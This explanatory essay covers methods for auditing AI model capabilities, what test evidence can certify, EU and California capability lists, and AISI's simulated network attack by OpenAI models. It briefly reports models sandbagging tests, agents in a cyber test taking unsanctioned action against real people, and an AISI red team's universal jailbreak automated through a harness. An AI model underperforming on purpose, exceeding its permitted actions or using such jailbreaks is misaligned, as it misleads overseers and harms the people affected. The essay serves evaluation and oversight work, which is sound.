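# Methods for auditing AI model capabilities and what their evidence can certify

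## What a capability audit has to establish

A capability audit is a systematic examination of what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can and cannot do, for people who will rely on the findings without repeating the work. These people may be regulators deciding whether a rule applies to the model, companies considering building on it, or insurers pricing the risk. Most of the models audited are large language models, which learn to predict text from enormous amounts of it and are then trained further to follow instructions and use software tools. Developers do not program in each ability separately. As Barnett and Thiergart point out in *Declare and Justify* (2024), developers do not know what a model can do until they test it, and sometimes they still do not know after testing.

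An auditor might ask whether a given model can break into a hardened company network unaided. "Hardened" means that the defenders have already closed the easy ways in, and "unaided" means that no person steers the model once it has started. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models for this ability, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models performed on a simulated network of this kind. The auditor's question could mean at least five different things, and evidence that settles one may leave the others open.

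### Capability, performance, propensity and affordance

If the model makes one attempt to attack the network and fails, the attack may have been beyond it. It's also possible that a tool crashed, the instructions were ambiguous, or the model ran out of computing time two steps from the end. The failed attempt is *performance*, which is what the model did on one occasion. *Capability* is what a model can do under some achievable set-up, whether or not it does so by default. Cognitive scientists have long made this distinction, and Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, apply it to AI. They imagine Kevin, who can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries and still has this ability when he gets some wrong in a badly lit room.

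Their own proposal is that a model has a capability to do something just when it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". The quotation marks are theirs, since they take no stand on whether a model is the sort of thing that can try. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) has a definition that is easier to compute. Take a range of queries $Q$ and a range of prompts $P$, score the model $M$ on each pairing with a metric $m$, and average the scores. The model has the capability if

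$$\mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q,\ p \sim P}\,[\,m(M; q, p)\,] \ge \tau$$

with the average staying significantly above the baseline $\tau$ and surviving small changes of wording. This suits a buyer who wants to know how the model will do on ordinary work. It suits a safety audit less well. If one phrasing in a hundred turns the model into a competent intruder, the average may hardly move, yet an attacker needs only to find that phrasing.

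Auditors have to choose how much effort still counts as "achievable" and state that choice. *Elicitation* is the effort to draw out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, computing time or further training. *The Master Key Hypothesis* calls a capability latent when prompting or steering brings it out, and absent when the model would need explicit training to acquire it. Barnett and Thiergart, by contrast, want evaluators to be able to fine-tune a model (train it a little further). So a model that needs a day of training before it can attack a network could lack the capability by the first standard and have it by the second.

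A model may also be able to do something that it rarely does. What a model tends to do is called its *propensity*. In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues give the example of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that usually refused requests for harmful content, though users showed with "jailbreak" prompts that it could produce such content. AISI tested its models with their cyber safeguards disabled, which prevents a refusal from being mistaken for an inability.

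Propensities also need a different kind of scale. Extra ability does not hurt performance on a task, so in the usual statistical model (a two-parameter logistic curve) the chance of success rises with ability and then levels off. A propensity, however, can be too strong or too weak. For example, an adviser with too much or too little appetite for risk gives bad advice. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) therefore models success as likely only when a propensity lies between a lower and an upper limit. The ordinary capability curve is the special case in which the upper limit has no effect.

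A system's *affordances* are the tools, permissions and connections available to it. Sharkey and colleagues use them to distinguish three kinds of capability. Absolute capabilities are everything the system could do given any affordances. Contextual capabilities are what it can do now with the affordances it has. Reachable capabilities include those and whatever it could do with affordances it could obtain from its current situation. In their example, a model cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web, find a calculator and add them there. A model without a command line cannot attack a network, but if it has a web browser and a means of payment, it may be able to rent a machine that has one, which an auditor would miss by testing the model without the browser.

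The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI uses the same division. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code requires providers to consider a model's propensities and affordances, as well as its capabilities, as sources of risk.

### Evaluation, verification and audit

Writers on AI accountability often use "audit", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably, as Bogen observes in *Assessing AI* (2025). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) separates them. *Evaluation* means measuring, characterising or analysing the properties of AI models or systems, or of the organisations operating them. *Verification* means confirming whether a specific claim is true. *Assessment* covers either or both. An *audit* is a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies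 and claims to provide assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the applicable standards.

Testing the model on a simulated network is an evaluation. If the developer then reports twenty attempts and no successes, checking the logs to confirm that there were only twenty, with no unfavorable attempts left out, is verification. An auditor may need to do both, and then signs a conclusion that outsiders can use, at a stated level of assurance.

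The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose cover much more than capabilities, including a company's information security, its internal use of its own models, and how it makes safety decisions. They warn of "abstraction error", the mistake of examining one part and treating the result as a conclusion about the whole. For example, a sound finding that a model cannot break into networks would not be evidence that its developer protects it well against theft. They also borrow from financial auditing the term "expectations gap", the difference between what the public believes an audit guarantees and the narrower job the auditor took on. The main way for auditors to prevent that gap is to word their claims carefully.

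### Five kinds of claim

| Kind of claim | How it might read for the network example |
|---|---|
| Presence | This model can take over this network from this starting position, with these tools and no human help. |
| Absence, or an upper bound | This model cannot take over such a network; or, it succeeds in fewer than one attempt in a hundred. |
| Position relative to a threshold | This model has (or has not) reached the level at which the developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. |
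| Generality | This model can take over hardened company networks, and not just the one in the test. |
| Sameness | The model on sale is the model the auditors tested; or, the new version is no better at intrusion than the old one. |

Presence claims tend to become narrower when someone examines how the test was run. AISI's network contained a configuration error that gave the models more access to internal systems than the testers had intended. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI as saying that the evaluation began "from a position of assumed compromise". The models still had no login credentials, yet the two newer ones took over the network. Their success supports the claim that they can do so from a foothold inside. The test did not settle whether they could have broken in from outside, which is a separate presence claim.

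A threshold claim requires a defined threshold, and Bogen advises evaluators to set it before they run the test. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can, without human intervention, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Evaluators could still disagree about what counts as "many" or "novel". OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for its Astra model, which was then unreleased. The company was admitting that the evidence would not support an absence claim, without making a presence claim. A policy can sensibly attach precautions to such an admission.

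Readers most often go beyond the evidence when they generalise from a result. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Peter Haigh, a senior official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said the result did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. The simulated network had automated protection on its machines, but no human or AI was responding to the attack.

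Whether the tested model is the same as the deployed one depends on what counts as the model. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its architecture and its parameters, the numbers fixed in training. They treat everything around it (the instructions a company inserts before the user's first message, the content filters, the method of picking each next word) as background conditions. They admit that this is largely a convention, and suggest counting a feature as part of the model to the extent that every evaluation holds it fixed. Sharkey and colleagues prefer to audit the whole system, because adding the manual for a piece of attack software to a harmless model's standing instructions may produce a dangerous system without changing the parameters. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding state the conditions under which it holds, and lapse when those conditions are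 no longer met. Proving that the tested and deployed models are identical is a separate technical problem.

### What successes and failures prove

A model that takes over a network once in a fair test is capable of taking over that network. Later failures can lower the estimate of how often it succeeds, but they don't change that conclusion. If a model fails, the test shows only that it did not succeed on that attempt, with that prompt and those tools. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that readers should take its results as "a floor, not a ceiling".

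Repeating a test gives stronger evidence that a model lacks a capability, but only up to a point. If a model succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance that it fails $n$ times running is $(1-p)^n$. A model with a true success rate of 5 per cent will fail all of twenty attempts about 36 per cent of the time, yet an attacker who can try a hundred times would almost certainly succeed. At the usual 95 per cent confidence, twenty straight failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 14 per cent, and it takes some 300 to lower that bound to 1 per cent. Even then, the bound holds only for the set-up tested, so failures with a poor prompt are not evidence of how the model would perform with a good one.

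Barnett and Thiergart list what must be true before a model's failures on tests can support a claim that it lacks a dangerous capability. The evaluators must have thought of all the relevant routes to harm. Their proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins for the dangerous act, must be ones that any model capable of the real act could pass. The elicitation must also have been good enough. If developers cannot justify these assumptions, the results support no conclusions beyond the specific tests. Barnett and Thiergart think justification may be possible for misuse by people, since the evaluators then have to match only what human attackers could find, and can work with better access than the attackers have. They see no clear way to justify the assumptions for a model acting autonomously, because it might use routes that no human has thought of or deliberately underperform on the test (*sandbagging*).

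One could object that nobody can list every route into a network, so no claim that a capable model lacks an ability would pass. Barnett and Thiergart largely accept this, and would halt development where the justification falls short. A less drastic option is to weaken the claim. An auditor may be able to defend the claim that an attacker with $10,000 and public tools would not break in, even without being able to show that the model cannot do it.

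Proxy tasks also have to meet a different condition when the claim is that a capability is present. Passing the proxy must then be *sufficient* for the real act, whereas a claim of absence requires it to be *necessary*. A quiz on basic networking might support a claim of absence, since a model that fails it badly probably can't carry out an intrusion, but a perfect score would prove very little. Passing a full simulated takeover would support a claim of presence, but failing it would be weak evidence of absence. Auditors who want to make both kinds of claim will usually need both kinds of test.

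An audit can also wrongly conclude that a model has a capability. Harding and Sharadin imagine that Kevin sorts every vase correctly because he has already seen them all with their labels, or because the forgeries happen to be the ones in worst condition. They also imagine a model that is instructed to answer 57 to every question and is then asked for 23 plus 34, so it gives the right answer without doing any addition. In the network test, a walkthrough of the exercise might have leaked into the model's training data, or the scoring program might accept the model's own output saying it succeeded.

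A test result may also reflect luck. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) holds that one passed test does not establish a capacity, any more than one failed test disproves it. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) likewise treats capability as a stable pattern across groups of similar test items, because a single wrong answer may come from ambiguous wording or from software that misread the reply. One success can still be enough, depending on the task and the claim. Guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right, but it will not complete a long attack in which every step has to work. A claim that a model "can do this reliably" always requires repeated success, while for some harmful acts, as Harding and Sharadin allow, a single instance may be reason enough for concern.

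### Reliability and validity

Most of these problems fall under two headings from measurement theory. A measurement has *reliability* if repeating it would give about the same result. The repeat might be the same test on another day, another grader reading the same logs, or a second team of auditors with the same evidence. Brundage and colleagues call agreement between auditors "inter-rater reliability". People also speak of a model doing something reliably, which is a different property. A model that gets into the network in three of ten attempts does not do so reliably, but the measurement is reliable if each team that repeats the test finds a rate near 30 per cent.

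*Validity*, or in full *construct validity*, means that a test measures the ability it names. Harding and Sharadin mention several signs of it: the test looks like a good match for the ability, gives the same results as other tests of that ability, and is distinct enough from tests of different abilities. If Kevin's examiners use only Yuan dynasty vases, his score is evidence about Ming vases only to the extent that the two are alike. Similarly, a test score is evidence about actual use only to the extent that the test resembles the conditions of use, which is called "ecological validity". Framework text from METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, instead uses the terms internal validity, external validity and reproducibility for much the same concerns.

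Help Net Security notes that AISI's simulated company had no cloud services, no real employees and none of the clutter that builds up in a working network. Some of these differences probably made the attack harder, because attackers often get in through employees and neglected machines. The lack of active defenders made it easier. It is hard to say whether a given real company would be easier or harder to attack overall, and more runs on the same network would not answer that.

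A highly reliable test can still have this sort of problem. Suppose the people who built a test network left the administrator's password in a file that anyone could open. The test would then measure the ability to open a file, even though every model would find the password on every run and every grader would agree on the score.

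## Capability categories in laws and model documentation

Auditors rarely choose which abilities to examine, because lawmakers, regulators or the developer's own staff have usually already written a *capability taxonomy*, a list of capability categories for use in tests, documentation or law. A developer has little reason to test for an ability that isn't on the list, and even less reason to report it. For developers of the largest models, the most important lists come from the European Union's AI Act and its accompanying code of practice, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), and the companies' own safety frameworks.

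### The European definitions

Whether the AI Act regulates a model depends partly on what the model can do. The Act's basic term is *general-purpose AI (GPAI) model*, which Article 3(63) defines as a model that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" (quoted in Vanschoren, 2025, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*). The definition does not specify how many tasks a model must perform or how competently. A large language model qualifies on any reasonable reading, but the lack of thresholds could matter a good deal to a company whose model only transcribes and translates speech.

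The Act imposes extra duties for models that pose a "systemic risk", and for these it relies on a second definition. Article 3(64), reprinted in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the ..." GPAI models. This threshold rises as the most advanced models improve, so on a literal reading, an unchanged model could have high-impact capabilities at release and lose them two years later. The definition also leaves unclear how to treat a model that equals the best at chemistry but lags in programming. Article 51(2) partly avoids these problems by presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used enough computation. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, including benchmark results. Its research service has published several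 outside studies proposing scientific methods for applying the definitions.

Providers (the Act's word for companies that place models on the market) must document every GPAI model, apart from some free and open-source ones. Annexes XI and XII specify the information they must give to the Commission's AI Office and to companies building on the model. For providers that sign the code, a standard form covers these duties. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) lists the form's headings as licensing, identification, technical specifications, intended and approved uses, integration, training method, data, and energy and computing. The heading closest to capabilities is intended and approved uses, but a developer's intentions are poor evidence of what a model can do.

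The code's chapter on safety and security, which applies only to models with systemic risk, covers capabilities much more fully. One appendix lists fourteen capabilities as possible sources of such risk. They include offensive cyber capabilities, help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, manipulation, autonomous operation, long-horizon planning, "self-reasoning", evading human oversight, self-replication, automating AI research, using tools and controlling physical systems. A parallel list has ten propensities, including hallucination (producing false information), discriminatory bias, unreliable performance, "lawlessness" and collusion with other AI models. Before release, the developer must send the AI Office a Model Report that describes the model's capabilities and propensities, gives all relevant test results, and justifies the conclusion that the risks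 are acceptable.

According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's GPAI rules since 2 August 2026, while an amending package, the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or later. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the GPAI rules. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* or the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mätzler adds that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions. The code remains voluntary. The Commission and the member states' AI Board have confirmed it as adequate,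 according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, but following it is not conclusive evidence that a provider has complied with the Act.

### Levels that developers set for themselves

The code leaves developers to decide how much capability is too much in a category such as "offensive cyber capabilities". For each systemic risk, they must define "tiers" in terms of capabilities. These must be "measurable" and include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.

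OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity is a threshold of this kind. It is much narrower than the category, but it is still described in words, so someone has to decide which test results would satisfy it. Anthropic's framework sorts models into AI Safety Levels, which in 2025 included protections meant to stop models from helping with CBRN weapons, especially biological ones. Vanschoren notes that Google DeepMind also has a framework and that the three companies have no common standards. One company's second tier therefore can't be compared with another's.

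SB 53 goes further in the same direction, because it defines the harms and leaves the capabilities almost entirely to the developer. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things:

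- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The law exempts risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than this kind of AI model. Whether a risk counts therefore depends partly on how the model's information compares with what other public sources provide.

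The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Developers of such models with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework describing how they set and assess thresholds for "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. Smaller frontier developers need only report details such as languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so it would probably allow an honest overestimate of a model's safety.

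California's text is also in force, and other states are copying it. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, identifies similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. From January 2027, a California department must recommend updates each year to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This review does not cover the list of catastrophic harms. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, notes that developers still write most of the disclosures themselves and that frontier models do not have to meet any substantive standard before release.

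### How people make the lists, and what follows

Most of these lists come from imagining a disaster and working backwards to the abilities a model would need to contribute to it. For a large cyberattack, this means identifying the abilities needed at each step. The code calls this "systemic risk modelling" and requires developers to do it for their own models. The European list therefore includes controlling physical systems but omits abilities with no clear link to a disaster, such as writing good poetry.

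Capability categories also depend on expert judgement and negotiation. Thirteen independent experts wrote the EU's code of practice with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including the companies that would have to follow it, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* that the final text came after months of negotiations. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry weakened California's bill. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) shows that the August 2025 version of the bill still defined "dangerous capability". The enacted law has no such definition, although this doesn't prove that lobbyists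 had it removed.

A list with this history has some predictable weaknesses as a measurement tool. Its categories vary widely in breadth. "Offensive cyber capabilities" covers everything from writing a convincing phishing email to breaking into a power station, while "process multiple modalities" refers to whether the model accepts images and sound as well as text. One entry, capabilities that could cause serious infringement of fundamental rights, describes a consequence without specifying which abilities would produce it.

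The categories also overlap. A model that takes over a simulated company network has shown offensive cyber capability, autonomous operation, long-horizon planning and tool use, so a developer could enter that one result under four headings. If the model fails, the auditor can't tell from the list which of the four it lacked. Deception is deliberately listed twice, as a capability and as an example of a harmful propensity, because being able to deceive is different from tending to do so.

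The listed categories have no units, so they cannot be used to say that one model has twice as much self-reasoning as another, or that a model's cyber capability is more advanced than its planning.

The European list has no separate entries for mathematics or coding, which Ziosi names among the areas of striking recent progress. The drafters could fairly argue that a list of risks doesn't need them, because these abilities matter to public safety only through others that are listed, such as hacking or AI research. But a developer could then fill in every category and still give a very partial account of what the model can do. The code partly allows for this by calling its lists "non-exhaustive" and requiring some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour.

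Still, the case for such lists is strong. A minister, a judge or an insurer can read one without knowing statistics. The categories are also closely tied to the harms people want to prevent, whereas a more scientific division of abilities might allow precise scores for "quantitative reasoning" without showing whether anyone should worry. Lists are also enforceable, because if a developer's report has no entry for offensive cyber capabilities, the AI Office can see the gap at once and demand an explanation. That would be much harder if no text had named the category.

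### Whether popular benchmarks cover the European list

A fixed list also makes it possible to check how much of it existing tests cover. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, did this for six *benchmarks*, standard sets of questions that developers use to compare models. They reviewed the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which benchmarks the companies reported, and chose five with some bearing on the code:

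- MMLU, 115,700 questions in the style of school, university and professional exams;
- BBQ, 58,492 questions that probe for social bias;
- CommonsenseQA, 10,962 questions of everyday reasoning;
- Big Bench Hard, 6,511 questions from varied tasks on which earlier models did badly;
- TruthfulQA, 790 questions that invite common falsehoods.

The researchers added Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions written by experts, to see whether a newer benchmark would do better. This brought the total to 194,955 questions, far too many to classify by hand, so they had a language model identify every capability and propensity on the European list that each question tested.

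To validate this judge, a team of researchers first labelled a sample of 597 questions themselves. Two or more of them labelled a fifth of the sample independently, and they settled disagreements by discussion. The team then compared three language models with these labels and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed with them best. The measure of agreement was Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

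where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate that chance alone would produce. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Gemini scored 0.75 on capabilities and 0.82 on propensities. In more concrete terms, it missed about a quarter of the capability labels that the experts had given, and about a fifth of those it assigned were ones the experts had not.

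| Category | Questions | Average share of a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Lack of performance reliability | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Processing multiple modalities | 9,502 | 7.9% |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 | 0.9% |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 | 0.02% |
| CBRN capabilities | 17 | 0.004% |
| Self-reasoning | 11 | 0.2% |
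| Autonomy | 5 | 0.002% |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 | 0% |
| Automating AI research | 0 | 0% |

Each percentage is an average over the six benchmarks, so TruthfulQA's 790 questions count as much as MMLU's 115,700. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one question can have several labels. Prandi and colleagues describe 61.6 per cent as a share of the questions relevant to regulation, but the figure matches their counts only as a share of all the questions in each benchmark. Their tables also contain a second, slightly different total for hallucination, 106,680. By either total, a little over half of all the questions received that label.

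The judge applied the hallucination label loosely. Most of the questions with that label come from MMLU, where the judge treated a question as a test of hallucination because a wrong answer would be a false statement. By that standard, any factual question tests for hallucination. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge this and make a similar point about the 9,502 questions on multiple modalities, most of which only describe a picture or diagram in words.

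Generous classification also inflates their summary figure that 88.2 per cent of the questions bear on harmful manipulation, one of the code's main systemic risks. The code doesn't specify which capabilities belong to which risk, so they made that mapping themselves and counted all the questions on hallucination and bias as relevant to manipulation. Only 642 questions, or 0.3 per cent, test the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive. They found 844 questions on loss of control among almost 195,000, but all except 31 of these are labelled "misalignment" and mostly test knowledge of ethical theories.

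The good kappa scores do little to support the numbers at the bottom of the table. If the judge's counts are roughly right, a sample of 597 questions would most likely contain none on cyberattacks or CBRN weapons, so the validation could hardly have tested whether the judge recognises them. Even if the experts had found none in the sample, that would have ruled out only a share above about 0.5 per cent, or some 1,000 questions in the whole collection. Prandi and colleagues argue that the gaps are too large for classification errors to explain, but I would put more weight on the nature of the benchmarks.

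The six are sets of questions with fixed answers, and such questions seem unlikely to test whether a model can copy itself to another machine.

The choice of benchmarks limits the result more seriously. The six do not include SecureBio, a biosecurity test that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported using, although it was listed in the company documents that Prandi and colleagues reviewed. They excluded the coding benchmarks as having little direct relevance to safety, and also left out the specialised and often confidential evaluations that developers commission from outside groups. In the same year, Vanschoren described cybersecurity testing as quite mature, and tests for manipulation and loss of control as being at an early stage. Since then AISI has run its simulated network attacks. The study therefore supports the claim that a developer could not have filled in the European list in 2025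 with scores from these popular benchmarks, but not its broader statement that no established methods exist for detecting these capabilities.

The list has also changed slightly since the study, which used thirteen capabilities and nine propensities. The final code has fourteen and ten, because it adds the entry on fundamental rights and splits "misalignment with human intent or values" in two. Neither change would add questions to the categories that had none.

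### From a category to a documentation entry

Suppose a developer has to report on the first capability in the European list, offensive cyber capabilities. It defines four tiers, the third of which is the unaided takeover of a hardened company network, and runs its tests. The entry in its Model Report might read as follows (the example is invented):

> The model did not reach Tier 3 for offensive cyber capabilities. It made 40 attempts on two simulated company networks, with safeguards off, command-line tools and a budget of $200 per attempt, and completed none. Two professional testers took over one of the networks in four days. In case the tests did not bring out the model's full ability, the developer applies the safeguards for one tier above the measured result. This finding no longer applies if the model receives further training or new tools.

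This would be a good entry. The code requires most of its contents: the tier, the test method, the elicitation, a human comparison where one applies, a safety margin, and the foreseeable conditions in which the developer's justification would no longer hold. The developer must also attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

By itself, the entry establishes that the developer has made these assertions to the AI Office. This is useful because the developer has committed to a definite statement that others can check, and can't later claim that it never considered the matter. If the AI Office follows up with a formal request, an incorrect or misleading reply can lead to a fine, as Mondaq explains.

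The entry doesn't prove that the assertions are true. A reader can't tell from it whether the developer made only 40 attempts or left out some successful ones. Even if the developer made only 40 attempts and all of them failed, the model's success rate could be as high as about 7 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Better prompts, a larger budget or different networks might also have changed the result. It's also unclear which version the developer tested, since the code uses "model" for a family of versions that can differ in their tools and safeguards.

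The attached samples help only a little. If a crashed tool had spoiled four of the 40 attempts, five transcripts drawn at random would miss all four about 57 per cent of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and it can evaluate the model itself if the developer's information is insufficient. It is unclear whether it has the staff and equipment to do so often. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three civil-society groups, researchers and members of the European Parliament urge the EU to build that capacity because the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

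People outside the AI Office would see less. The code requires developers to publish a summary of the Model Report, with sensitive details removed, only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. In California the developer would publish a summary of its assessment and results, and could redact trade secrets or anything that might endanger security. It would have to describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allowed, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A buyer might then learn that the model had not reached Tier 3, but not that this finding rested on 40 attempts.

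## Testing a model on tasks

Most evidence about capabilities comes from behavioural tests, in which testers give a model a task and record how well it does. The testers don't need to understand the model's inner workings, and they can give a person the same task for comparison. But the score reflects the testers' choices as well as the model's ability. A developer who reports forty attempts and no successes has decided what counts as an attempt, which tools the model may use and when to stop it.

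### From a claim to a score

Testers should first state the claim they want to test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) separates three kinds: that a model can do something when testers try hard to draw it out, that a developer's safeguards hold up under attack, and that one model does better than another under equal conditions. Each kind needs a different test. For example, a test of safeguards has to leave them on, but AISI switched them off to find out what OpenAI's models could do on Zero Energy, its simulated company network.

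The next step is to choose tasks or build them. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. The network has three groups of Windows systems, one each for the fictional company's offices, IT management and research. The builders planted weaknesses for an attacker to find in AISI's earlier *cyber ranges* (simulated networks for testing attacks), but not in Zero Energy. This makes it more like a real network, but failures are harder to interpret because AISI knew of no route to the goal. If every model had failed, the testers would have struggled to tell whether the models were too weak or the task was impossible.

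Then the testers set up tools and a budget. A language model only produces text, so to act as an *agent*, working through a task in many steps, it needs a *harness*, software that passes its commands to tools, returns the results and keeps track of the work so far. On Zero Energy, the models worked from a computer running Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with hacking tools, and AISI gave them no internet access. This may have lowered their scores, because they couldn't look things up as a real attacker could. But AISI had already had an incident in 2026 in which agents in a routine cyber test took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The budget limits time, money, attempts or *tokens*, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.

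The next step is elicitation, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes one careful way of doing it. METR's staff first try a new model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a harness that suits it and fix failures unrelated to ability. They then run the model on a separate, larger set, because tuning the harness on those tasks might raise the model's score on them without improving its performance on anything else.

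A run on Zero Energy succeeded if the model recovered the password hash (the scrambled form in which Windows stores a password) of the main administrator's account in the research network. A program can check the hash, and no model could guess it. A real intruder would usually want to do more, such as copy documents without anyone noticing.

Finally, the testers compare the result with a threshold or with people. AISI judged that its results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models. The results are a good fit for the half of OpenAI's definition about devising new attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal. A test on one simulated network can't show whether the models meet the other half, which concerns unknown flaws in many real critical systems.

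Comparisons with people can use success rates, time or money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a method that finds the budget at which spending on a person or a model would produce the same improvement. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people spend about $2,500 on each 1 per cent gain in speed, but called this figure very uncertain. METR tested six models with up to $10,000 each per run. The budgets at which they stopped being better value than people ranged from $0 to $3,300.

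### The result on Zero Energy

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 successes in 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 successes in 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No successes | – | – |

Mathur reports that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. AISI's staff saw the two Astra models form hypotheses, design experiments to test them, and build or repair their own tools, which no model had done on the earlier ranges.

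The set-up error, in the network's router, let the models forge connections that appeared to come from inside the network, according to Help Net Security. They could then reach protected services without the attack stage of breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it worked badly in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

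The error weakens the claim about what the Astra models can do more than it weakens the comparison between models. It was in the network itself, so it presumably gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same head start, and Sol still failed. AISI plans to test the next version from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside, which would show separately whether a model can get in and whether it can take over afterwards.

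### Questions, agent tasks, experts and trials with people

Question sets are the easiest kind of test to run. A program can ask a model thousands of questions and mark the answers in an afternoon, and another team can repeat the test exactly. Question sets work best for testing knowledge, which is only part of what a computer intrusion requires.

Agent tasks require the model to do the work. The smaller ones test a single skill. AISI has 95 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must find hidden text by, say, breaking a cipher or exploiting a website. ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports average pass rates on the hardest level of 71.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 68.6 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a difference within the margin of error. A cyber range tests whether the model can combine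 such skills over many hours, but each run costs far more, so testers do fewer.

In expert red-teaming, specialists attack the model or its safeguards by hand and change their approach as they learn. When AISI's team did this with GPT-5.5, it found a "universal jailbreak", a single pattern that got the model to produce harmful cyber content for every malicious query OpenAI had supplied. The team then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that inserted the pattern automatically and kept it in place over long exchanges. No fixed set of questions would have produced that attack. But red-teaming results are not very reliable, because a second team might find something else or nothing. When a team finds no successful attack, that result is hard to interpret without knowing who the experts were and how long they had.

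None of these methods measures how much a model helps a person. To measure that, researchers compare people who do a task with the model to people who do it without, ideally assigning them at random. In METR's 2025 trial, software developers took 19 per cent longer when they used AI tools, according to METR's summary, which the mathematics education site 3Blue1Brown reproduces. The developers had expected to take 24 per cent less time, and experts had forecast savings of 38 to 39 per cent. Those tools are now well out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current models. The mistaken forecasts are still a good reason to distrust an audit that estimates a model's usefulness to attackers by asking experts.

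Such trials are slow and expensive, and for weapons or cyberattacks the participants can only work on safe substitutes. AISI didn't run one on Zero Energy, so it did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker. That attacker might do better than the model alone by correcting its mistakes, or might mostly hinder it.

### How the set-up changes the score

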